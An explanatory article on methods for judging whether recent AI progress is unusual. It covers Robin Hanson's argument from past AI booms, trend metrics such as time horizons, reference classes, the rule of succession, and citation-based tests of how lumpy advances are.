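# How unusual is recent AI progress? Methods for judging whether "this time is different"

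## What it means to ask whether AI progress is unusual

Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do work that otherwise takes human thought, has gone through several booms, and during each one people said it was different from the rest. Forecasters, economists and AI researchers test that claim by comparing the present boom with earlier ones, measuring the size of individual advances, and fitting trends to test scores to see whether the rate of improvement has changed. They also check the results against spending, effects on jobs and the record of past forecasts.

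The phrase "this time is different" had a bad reputation before anyone applied it to AI. The investor John Templeton counted it among the costliest in investing, and the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made it the title of their 2009 book on eight centuries of financial crises. Fortune (2026) reported that the phrase was everywhere again by May 2026. Its history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show whether AI is different, since some technologies did turn out to be.

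In September 2019, two interviewers from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University what could change his views. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he remarks that discussions of AI tend to return to the same questions: "Is this time different? Are we seeing unusual stuff now?" To find out, he wanted a score for the importance of each advance, weighted by field, kind of advance and metric (a number that tracks one kind of AI performance or effect over time). Researchers could then see whether the size of improvements was changing over the years.

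Someone would have to choose the weights, and Hanson did not say how. To compare a program that beats the best human players at Go with one that halves the errors in speech recognition, his scheme needs a number for each and a way to weigh board games against speech. A person worried about jobs would probably rate the speech program higher, while a person interested in planning and search might prefer the Go program. Capability indices, which combine many test results into one score per AI model, are the closest thing to his scheme in use today.

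### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that this time is different may mean that AI progress is fast, that it comes in larger steps, that it is speeding up, or that it has changed in kind. Evidence for one of these claims is often used to argue for another, even though one can easily be true when another is false.

Suppose the best AI system on some test scores 100 points, and each year for six years a new system adds 10 points, reaching 160. This is the ordinary pace. The table below shows three variations on this invented series, each starting from 100 and lasting six years.

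| Case | New systems | Final score | Average gain per year | Largest single gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | One every 12 months, 10 points each | 160 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast only | One every 6 months, 10 points each | 220 | 20 | 10 |
| Larger steps only | One every 36 months, 30 points each | 160 | 10 | 30 |
| Speeding up only | 10 points after 30 months, 10 after another 24, 10 after another 18 | 130 | 5 | 10 |

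In the fast case, progress runs at twice the ordinary pace, but no single system stands out and the pace never changes. With larger steps, the public would see two major launches and long periods without news, but the score after six years would be the same as at the ordinary pace. In the last case, progress accelerates from 4 points a year to 5 and then to almost 7, but remains slower than the ordinary pace throughout. If the acceleration continued long enough, progress would become fast as well.

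A change in kind would be a change in whatever produces the numbers in the table, so nothing in the table could show one. Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience is a guide only while the field stays in a similar "regime", meaning similar problems, tools, people and incentives. A change in kind is a change of regime, and people disagree about what would count as one.

The most testable version comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a formal model of AI systems that speed up research into better AI systems. In this model, the regime changes when that feedback loop can sustain itself, so that progress accelerates even if neither computing power nor the number of human researchers grows. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, uses nearly the same criterion in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that AI is a "normal technology"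 in its effects unless some discontinuity arrives, for example through AI that improves itself.

Others look for the difference in what the technology replaces. Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who went on leave to work for Anthropic after finishing his paper, sees AI in one sense as the latest in a line of technologies that includes electricity, semiconductors and the internet. But in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of that paper, Jones (2026) also gives a reason to think AI is different: earlier machines took over physical tasks or a few narrow mental ones, which made human intelligence more valuable, whereas a machine that could do every mental task would automate intelligence itself.

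Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks the change has already begun. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes his test, which is to imagine sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years and ask whether it would have looked like the start of a "Singularity", the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding. Aaronson says it would have. The test is a fair standard for astonishment because it compares the present with what a well-informed person expected in 2006, but it is weaker evidence about mechanism. Twenty years of rapid, steady progress could have astonished the Aaronson of 2006 without any change of regime.

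Conversely, the way research gets done could change a great deal without the change showing up in a chart of results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI might take over a growing share of AI research merely to keep progress going at its current pace.

### Metric, baseline and period

"Unusual" has no meaning without a metric, a baseline and a period. The baseline is the earlier rate or pattern used for comparison, such as the 10 points a year in the table. The period is the time span measured, such as the six years from 2019 to 2025.

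The choice of metric alone can reverse the answer to whether AI progress is unusual. One popular metric is the time horizon, published by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but warns that the tasks come mainly from software and research engineering. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with those OpenAI and Google had reported for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

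Hanson gave the older example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. AlphaGo seemed well ahead of trend if one plotted the strength of Go programs against time, but Hanson recalled from a blog post that it was on trend if one plotted strength against the computing power each program used.

A trend is the line or curve that an analyst fits to a metric's past values, such as "doubling every seven months since 2019". Fitting involves judgement, because several curves can pass through the same points and then diverge. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits the recent record into two components, the underlying language models and the "reasoning" training that developers added later. In its model, what looks like one exponential is two successive bursts, and growth ends if breakthroughs stop. So far the simpler curve has predicted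 new results better. The think tank FAI reports that on the day a preprint argued that time horizons were about to level off, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential.

The choice of scale also matters, especially for the claim that progress is speeding up. Equal distances on a chart represent equal amounts added on a linear scale and equal multiplications on a logarithmic one. The ordinary series above is a straight line on a linear scale, but it slows down on a logarithmic scale, because its first gain is 10% and its last, from 150 to 160, is under 7%. A time horizon that doubles at equal intervals, from one hour to two, four and eight, is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale it stays near the bottom of the chart and then rises steeply near the right-hand edge. The chart would have this shape whatever year it was drawn, so exponential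 growth on a linear scale reliably gives the impression that something extraordinary has just begun.

Some AI companies have had to face these choices because they have promised extra safeguards if progress becomes unusual. In OpenAI's safety framework, the threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress that AI's own contribution to research could plausibly explain. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which doesn't specify the size of the acceleration or the period.

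*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) turned this language into a single test of whether progress has run at five times the baseline rate for at least three months. This is closer to Anthropic's doubling than it sounds. Three months at five times the baseline rate produce fifteen months' worth of progress, which is a year more than expected, and a year at double the rate also produces a year more than expected. The paper also requires a baseline from a fixed period, because a steady acceleration would raise a moving baseline too, and the test might never detect a break.

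Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which was created by the research institute Epoch AI. Their baseline was the difference between two earlier Anthropic models, a rise of 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the score rose at 2.66 times the baseline rate. When they measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos, they got 3.29 times the baseline rate.

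So Mythos was well above a doubling and well short of a fivefold rise, and the size of the excess depended on which predecessor it was compared with. Each of these rates also rests on just two models, with scores that the researchers had to extract from a PDF, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. The choice of threshold can decide whether a change counts as acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, reports that progress on a similar index became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 that its test for acceleration required.

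### Comparing the present with other cases

A baseline can also come from the outcomes of similar past episodes, rather than from the same metric. Forecasters call this the outside view, and it sets aside the details of the present case. For instance, to estimate how long a team will take to write a school curriculum, a forecaster would look up how long other teams took and ignore this team's own plan. The past cases used for comparison are called the reference class, which in this example is other curriculum projects.

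AI in 2026 belongs to many reference classes. Hanson uses earlier AI booms, which he says have come roughly every thirty years (*Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Future of Life Institute podcast, November 2022). Someone who adopts that class will expect interest and funding to fall again. Jones starts from electricity, semiconductors and the internet, a class that would lead an analyst to expect decades of economic change. Both are outside views. The data can't show which class is right, but an analyst can ask what the past cases have in common with the present one and whether those features drove the outcome.

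### What depends on the answer

Hanson cared about the question because it affects when people should start preparing for powerful AI. He told AI Impacts that people who prepare for a technology long before it exists know too little about it to be useful, and compared them to people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He advised watching for the right time to start, perhaps with a tracking system that would signal it. This works if progress comes in many small steps, because observers can then see powerful AI approaching, but they may get no warning if a single step could cover most of the distance.

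The answer also determines how far anyone can extrapolate. In the 2022 podcast, Hanson said he estimates how far machines have come in 20 years towards doing nearly everything that people do, and how far they still have to go. If the remaining distance is five times as long, it will take another century. His own estimates had come to several centuries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also projects a past rate forward, but it uses the seven-month doubling and arrives at systems roughly 5,000 times as capable by 2030 as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with capability measured by the tasks that a system completes with 80% success. Both projections assume that the past rate will hold, but they use different metrics and periods, so one forecast spans a few years and the other a few hundred.

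In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Bergal (2019), one of his two interviewers, noted that this was much longer than the 50 years AI researchers gave. Hanson saw no sign that the AI boom at the time differed from earlier ones. He said people had pointed to impressive demonstrations in every boom, and that AlphaGo was impressive in the same way as the best programs of earlier decades.

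By late 2026 AI systems carry out research tasks inside the companies that build them, and they match or beat people on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. Aaronson no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. It finds that superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

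## The argument from earlier AI booms

For most of the field's history, AI forecasts overestimated progress. Hanson saw this firsthand. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that as a graduate student in Chicago around 1982, he read about Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Newspapers were predicting that AI would soon transform the economy and the job market. Hanson believed them, and in 1984 he moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI.

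He now uses that boom and others as evidence against the present one. His argument, put together from things he said between 2014 and 2022, goes like this:

1. There have been several earlier booms of interest in AI.
2. In each one, people pointed mainly to demonstrations that had impressed them.
3. None of the booms led to machines that could do nearly everything people do.
4. From the outside, the present boom looks like the earlier ones.
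5. So it will probably end as they did.

People often reply that this boom has cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data. In a 2014 post excerpted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All*, Hanson answers that most of the earlier booms had those too. He also explains how machines could improve exponentially for decades without a jobs crisis. How good a machine must be to take over a job may vary by many factors of ten, with jobs spread fairly evenly across that range.

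For example, suppose the thresholds span ten orders of magnitude, with a tenth of all jobs in each. Machines that double in ability every two years improve tenfold in about 6.6 years, so they take over about 1.5% of jobs a year and need 66 years to take them all. Job losses are slow and steady even though progress is exponential, but only because the jobs are spread evenly. If half of all jobs sat within a single order of magnitude, the same machines would take over that half in under seven years.

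### The boom of the 1950s and 1960s

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Georgetown's Léon Dostert said machine translation might be working in important fields within three to five years. Two years later, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early neural network, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 tries. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

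Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Simon's best-known forecast was that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. It comes from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, so his deadline was 1985, although The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates the forecast to 1956.

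Governments provided most of the money for early AI research and later withdrew much of it. In 1966 a committee advising the US agencies that paid for machine translation found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion". Programs that searched through possibilities could handle toy problems, but the number of possibilities grew far too fast on real ones. Britain then ended most of its support, and the US defence research agency DARPA also cut back. People later called such periods of reduced funding AI winters.

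The research boom coincided with public alarm about automation. In 1964 a group of academics and activists warned President Johnson that "cybernation", the combination of computers and automatic machines, would break the link between jobs and income. Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution* concludes that no urgent job displacement followed, and US unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. Some people closer to the factories had been calmer. According to The American Interest, Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, expected automation to remove the dirtiest jobs and create better ones.

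### The boom of the 1980s

The next boom rested on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. A prominent example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to choose the parts for customers' computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan began its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build machines that could reason and converse, and DARPA responded with a programme that spent about $1 billion over the following decade. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

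Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations had become as fast and much cheaper. DARPA's new head of computing research cut AI funding the same year, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 well short of its aims.

### How many booms were there?

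Hanson's list of booms changes from one interview to the next. The table compares what he told AI Impacts in 2019 and the Future of Life Institute in 2022 with the historical record.

| Period | Hanson in 2019 | Hanson in 2022 | Historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820s | Not listed | Burst of concern | Dispute over machines and jobs |
| 1910s | Not listed | Boom | No electronic computers |
| 1930s | Boom | Boom | Debate over machines and unemployment; no AI research |
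| 1960s–70s | Boom | Boom in the 1960s | AI boom from about 1956, over by 1974 |
| 1980s–90s | Boom in the 1990s | Boom in both decades | AI boom from about 1980 to 1987, then a winter |
| 2010s | Boom | Boom, past its peak | Boom in deep learning from 2012 |

The 1930s are a poor fit for an AI boom. There was an automation scare, and John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that technical efficiency was rising "faster than we can deal with the problem of labour absorption". But nobody was demonstrating thinking machines to investors, and the term "artificial intelligence" dates only from 1955. The 1990s are a poor fit as well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the dot-com boom was mostly about the internet, and Hanson himself said AI was only part of it.

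This leaves two clear AI booms before the present one, too few to establish a 30-year cycle. Hanson also got the timing wrong by relying on the cycle. In November 2022, he thought the current boom was at its tail end, or at least past its peak, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month.

### Does the present boom look the same?

The demonstrations of the 1950s and 1980s were real achievements, but each program did one thing. The Logic Theorist could not translate Russian, and XCON handled only Digital's computers. In *Another AI Winter*, a December 2019 reply to Hanson, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey gave self-driving software as his best example of something new. He considered it much more general than AlphaGo or anything from the earlier booms. Large language models are far more general than self-driving software, since a single model can translate, write programs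 and prove theorems.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) raised a good objection to this. The tests that language models were then passing, from reading comprehension to the bar exam, required no knowledge of a particular workplace, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without backtracking. Passing many of them was therefore like winning several tennis tournaments, which wouldn't lead anyone to expect the player to win the Tour de France. This was a fair description of GPT-4, but not of the systems of 2026. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that nobody could solve without backtracking, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities is already happening.

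Commercial use is easier to compare, because Hanson said in advance what would impress him. In the 2022 podcast he called paying customers the most direct sign that a new technology was about to cause a big change. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years. OpenAI's revenue for 2024 alone was reportedly $3.7 billion. The hardware market changed too. McCluskey noted in 2019 that the chip designer Nvidia got 24% of its revenue from data centres, and only part of that came from AI. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, data centres brought in 88% of its revenue.

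Companies can have high revenue without making a profit, however. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a wager made in May 2025, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money on products that competitors could easily match. High share prices are even weaker evidence of a real break. Hanson expected investors to bid up AI companies if one was coming, and in 2022 he saw less of this than in the dot-com years. Investors have since bid them up enormously, but they did the same for internet companies shortly before the crash.

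Hanson also proposed a test based on job losses. In *This AI boom will also bust*, published in December 2016, he compared the new machine-learning methods to a better kind of pipe that only worked in the very largest sizes. They made for dramatic demonstrations, but most of the value lay in small, simple applications where older methods did as well or better. He wrote that even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be within the historical range for automation. To show clearly that this time was different, automation would also have to displace ten more occupations of that size in the same period. Nothing close to this had happened by late 2026.

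The resemblance to earlier booms has therefore weakened most in generality and sales, where those booms were weakest, and least in the effect on employment. Free Systems finds the same split in everyday experience. People who use chatbots to help them write may well be underwhelmed, while people who use coding agents find it hard not to feel that something profound is changing.

### A boom can end while progress continues

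Investors could lose interest in AI, as they once did in American railways. EconoFact, a publication that explains economic research, cites the railways as a precedent for a technology boom that outran demand. Railway companies borrowed heavily and built more track than anyone yet needed. According to EconoFact, many of them went bankrupt when investors stopped buying their bonds, and the panic of 1873 followed. Yet the country had about three times as much track in 1890 as in 1870.

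AI's own record is similar. Many of the failed predictions came true later than forecast. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Self-driving cars looked close in 2007, when several vehicles completed a DARPA race through simulated city traffic. Second Thoughts still described them as not ready 16 years later, but by the spring of 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week.

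Hanson agrees that progress continued between booms. In the podcast he described 70 years of fairly steady improvement in hardware and algorithms, with plenty of activity even at the low points. But if progress is steady and only attention rises and falls, neither the excitement of a boom nor its end is good evidence of how far AI still has to go. Hanson therefore needs a separate estimate of that distance to conclude that human-level AI is far off, and he gets one by asking researchers how far their own specialities have come in 20 years.

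In 2019, McCluskey thought publicity aimed at laymen had peaked but expected AI-related growth to continue for about five years. He gave a 10% chance that AI as a whole would clearly go into decline, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the outcome would be ambiguous.

### What a handful of failures can prove

Even if every earlier boom was a fair comparison, there have been very few of them. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened so far. After s successes in n tries, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If we accept all four of the earlier booms on Hanson's 2022 list (the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1980s–90s), then n is 4, and s is 0 because none of them led to human-level AI. The estimated chance that the next boom will lead to it is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1 in 6.

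The formula assumes that each boom has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of four failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴, so low values of p become more likely, but high ones remain possible. The estimate is the average of p weighted by (1 − p)⁴, which is 1/30 divided by 1/5, or 1/6. Counting only the two well-documented AI booms gives 1 in 4. The estimate would fall to 1 in 100 after 98 failed booms.

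Hanson's rough figure is similar to the rule's, which is 1 in 7 after five failures. He said that if people had forecast imminent change five times and been wrong each time, the chance this time was "maybe no more than one in five", but he added that this could still be worth paying attention to.

None of these numbers deserves much trust, because they depend mostly on the starting assumption. Before any booms, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 2, which is very high for something as hard as human-level AI. A sceptic who starts at 1 in 100, as if 98 failures were already on record, moves only to 1 in 104 after four more. The record of booms can't settle the disagreement between this sceptic and someone who starts at 1 in 2, since it barely changes the sceptic's estimate and leaves the other person with odds most people would take seriously.

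The rule also assumes that every boom has the same chance of success. If hardware doubles in performance every two years, roughly the rate Hanson describes, then a boom in 2020 starts with about a billion times the computing power per dollar of one in 1960. Failures at the earlier level are weak evidence about the later one. Powered flight, for example, succeeded in 1903 after decades of failed attempts.

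### Three reference classes

The estimate changes again if AI is compared with something other than earlier AI booms. Forecasters call the choice of comparison the reference-class problem, and the three classes below are the main alternatives.

| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI booms | 1950s–60s, 1980s | Interest and funding fall; human-level AI does not arrive in this boom |
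| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, semiconductors, the internet | Large changes spread over decades, with modest effects on annual growth |
| Shifts in the world's growth rate | The arrival of humans, farming, industry | A rare transition, followed by growth many times faster |

General-purpose technologies are technologies with uses across the whole economy. Jones points out that US output per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, and all three technologies in the table arrived during that time. He explains that AI may also be slow to affect growth because tasks depend on one another, so the ones machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. If AI eventually automated nearly all of those tasks, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

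Hanson himself uses growth shifts as his reference class when he looks further ahead. At a 2016 seminar reported by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he named humans, farming and industry as the three most disruptive transitions in history. In rounded figures from his earlier research, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

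This class makes explosive growth conceivable, but it has even fewer members than the class of AI booms and is little help in predicting when the next shift will come or what will cause it. In 2016, Hanson guessed that the cause would be AI in the form of "ems", computer emulations of whole human brains, some time in the next century.

The causes of past outcomes give some grounds for choosing between these comparisons. The AI booms ended when programs that worked in demonstrations failed in ordinary use, and today's revenue is evidence that this has changed. Electricity was slow to raise growth because factories had to be redesigned around it and there was much work it could not do. Similar limits still apply to AI, so general-purpose technologies such as electricity are the better guide for the next decade or so. The case for a growth shift depends on AI removing those limits by doing all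 the work, including the work of improving AI.

### What sceptics have said since 2023

Hanson has held to a long timeline, though his dates vary. In a March 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the next growth transition "sometime in the next few centuries", lasting about a decade and leading to an economy that doubles every few months or faster. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, around the start of 2024, he discussed both full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a possible pause in innovation for several centuries. Liron Shapira, who debated him in July 2024, called his position "connected to a lot of different supporting beliefs" in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Hanson could keep his long timeline even if the boom argument failed.

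Other sceptics have focused on AI's finances. A bet made in May 2025 was on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, at odds that implied a 16.67% chance. One commenter later judged that the bet's conditions for a crash could no longer be met, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the revenue thresholds for both years.

Third Bit's *A Short History of Fads* (May 2026) made the financial version of Hanson's argument. It held that AI companies' valuations had run well ahead of their revenue since about 2023, based on a story that people had also told about nuclear power, expert systems and earlier neural networks. It did not expect AI companies to become worthless, just as the railways had not, but it asked who would bear the losses when valuations fell. By September, Moll and Imas were calling themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and doubted only that GDP would keep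 up with it.

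## The size of single advances: a few large steps or many small ones

Individual advances can be larger without total progress being faster. Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. A field that becomes 100 times as efficient in ten years may have taken two tenfold steps or about 48 steps of 10% each, and its progress is much lumpier in the first case.

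Efficiency gains multiply, so it is natural to measure a step's share of the total by its logarithm. If two tenfold steps produce a hundredfold gain, each then accounts for half of it. If we subtracted instead, the second step, from 10 to 100, would count as ten times as much progress as the first, from 1 to 10, although both multiply efficiency by ten.

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson explained how lumpiness affects the case for preparing early. In the extreme case, human-level AI arrives in one step at an unpredictable time. If the average wait is two centuries, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year, including next year, and he agreed that this would be high enough to justify preparing now. If progress comes in many small steps, the wait will be perhaps 10% longer or shorter than two centuries, which rules out next year. Lumpiness also affects competition, because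 a team that finds one very large advance could get far ahead of all the others.

### Hanson's citation test

In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson proposed using citations to test whether machine learning had become unusually lumpy. Researchers tend to cite important papers more often than minor ones, so if a few big advances account for most of a field's progress, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

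His test relies on a regularity that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found across disciplines. Raw citation counts differ widely between fields. An article with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when the researchers divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the results for all the fields they studied fell on nearly the same curve.

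That curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve. The lognormal curve's shape depends only on the spread s, the standard deviation of that logarithm. Radicchi and colleagues estimated s² at 1.3 for all fields together, so s is about 1.14. Their estimates of s² for single fields ranged from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anaesthesiology, and the estimate for cybernetics, the only computer science category, was also 1.3.

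The spread, s, determines the top papers' share of citations. The top 1% of papers begin 2.33 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. Weighting each paper by its citations moves the curve up by s standard deviations without changing its width, so the cut-off is then only 2.33 − s standard deviations above the new middle. The top 1% therefore hold a share of citations equal to Φ(s − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve below x standard deviations from its middle. For the top 10%, 1.28 replaces 2.33.

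| Spread s | Citations of the middle paper, relative to the average | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 22% | 3% |
| 1.14 (measured) | 52% | 44% | 12% |
| 2 | 14% | 76% | 37% |
| 3 | 1% | 96% | 75% |

At the measured spread, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of citations, and the estimates for individual fields fall between 9% and 16%. A field with a spread of 2 would be easy to spot, because its top 1% would hold 37%. Single papers hold even smaller shares. In the cybernetics sample of 704 articles from 1999, the most-cited article had 100 citations, or 1.7% of the total.

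The regularity is weaker than it first seemed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested it on about 750,000 articles in 184 fields. If all fields followed one curve, about 10% of the articles in each would belong to the overall top 10%. In 55 fields the proportion was below 9% or above 11%, while chance alone would produce only about 13 such fields. It was 7% in crystallography and 14% in materials science for paper and wood. Part of the disagreement came from uncited articles, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When Waltman and colleagues also left them out, 23 of 176 fields were outside the range, compared with an expected 14.

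Machine learning would therefore count as unusually lumpy only if it departed from the common curve by more than fields ordinarily do. A difference as large as the one between spreads of 1.14 and 2 would still be enough.

### What one large advance can show

Hanson wrote his post after disagreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated since 2008 whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom".

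Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, rapid gains were unlikely because AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge about each field and special components from many companies. But DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and built a stronger player. Its design was also simpler than the original AlphaGo's, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening professionals to being far better than them, without needing to improve their own design.

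Hanson replied that one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes vary, and the same goes for one large advance in AI. Two in a row would be stronger evidence.

The lognormal curve can show when this is right. Suppose a field produces 1,000 advances. The chance that at least one is 30 or more times the average size is 17% if the spread is 1.14 and 97% if it is 2. Seeing at least one therefore favours the lumpier hypothesis by nearly 6 to 1, which is more than Hanson's earthquake comparison suggests. Seeing at least two favours it by about 54 to 1.

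With 10,000 advances, the chance of at least one that large is 85% even at the smaller spread, so an observer learns almost nothing from seeing one. How much AlphaGo Zero should have changed anyone's mind depends on how many advances it was the largest of and how much larger it was than the average, and neither man gave a figure for those quantities.

Hanson also doubted that Go was a good guide to progress toward human-level AI. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier post about Go programs, he compared companies with countries. One innovation can transform a company's product, but a country's economy grows more steadily because it combines the work of many companies. He likened a Go program to a single product and argued that a human-level AI would need abilities about as varied as a whole economy's. If progress were an average over 100 abilities, doubling one would raise the average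 by only 1%. He invited his opponents to collect a dataset of software innovations and show that some AI programs broke this pattern.

In 2019 he conceded to AI Impacts that the original AlphaGo was "a lump", but said it was not out of line with the earlier history of computing.

### Size or rank?

Hanson's test depends on citations reflecting the size of an advance, but they may reflect only its rank within its field. Suppose the best paper of the year in each field always receives about 40 times the average number of citations, the second-best a little less, and so on. Every field would then have the same citation curve, even if the best paper in one field was revolutionary and the best in another was a minor improvement.

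Hanson added this objection to his post a few days after publishing it. He answered that it would be surprising if fields differed greatly in lumpiness and citations did not show it, and he asked for clear evidence that the sizes of advances vary so much between fields. He also suggested looking at patent values, which might be a more direct measure.

The objection deserves more weight than he gave it. The review article he quoted in the post explains the common curve partly by popularity, because a paper with more citations is more likely to gain another. Such a process could produce the same curve whatever the sizes of the advances. Radicchi and colleagues also point out that the votes candidates receive in proportional elections follow a similar curve, with an s² of about 1.1, so competition for attention may be enough to explain the curve. An ordinary curve for machine learning would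 therefore be weak evidence that its advances are of ordinary size.

Nobody appears to have published the test for recent AI papers, although the data are now almost old enough. Waltman and colleagues counted citations over ten years, and found that differences between fields became much larger when they counted only the first three years. A ten-year count for papers from 2017 will be complete at the end of 2026. The earlier studies used journal articles, but a test of AI will have to include conference papers, because machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The test will still miss advances that are kept secret, as many AI companies' methods now are, because unpublished work collects no citations however large the advance.

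### Which innovations made training more efficient

Researchers can avoid the problem with citations by measuring how much each innovation contributed to a known result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for the computation needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without certain innovations, then compared how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. If a model needs twice as much computation without an innovation, that innovation contributed a factor of 2.

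Most innovations brought smaller gains than that. Changes to the way a network encodes word order, keeps its internal values in range or adjusts itself during training each improved efficiency modestly. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as one from before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9.

The switch to the Transformer was a large advance. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes all the words of a passage together during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over LSTMs grows with the amount of computation. They estimated the advantage at about 77-fold at the computing scale of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

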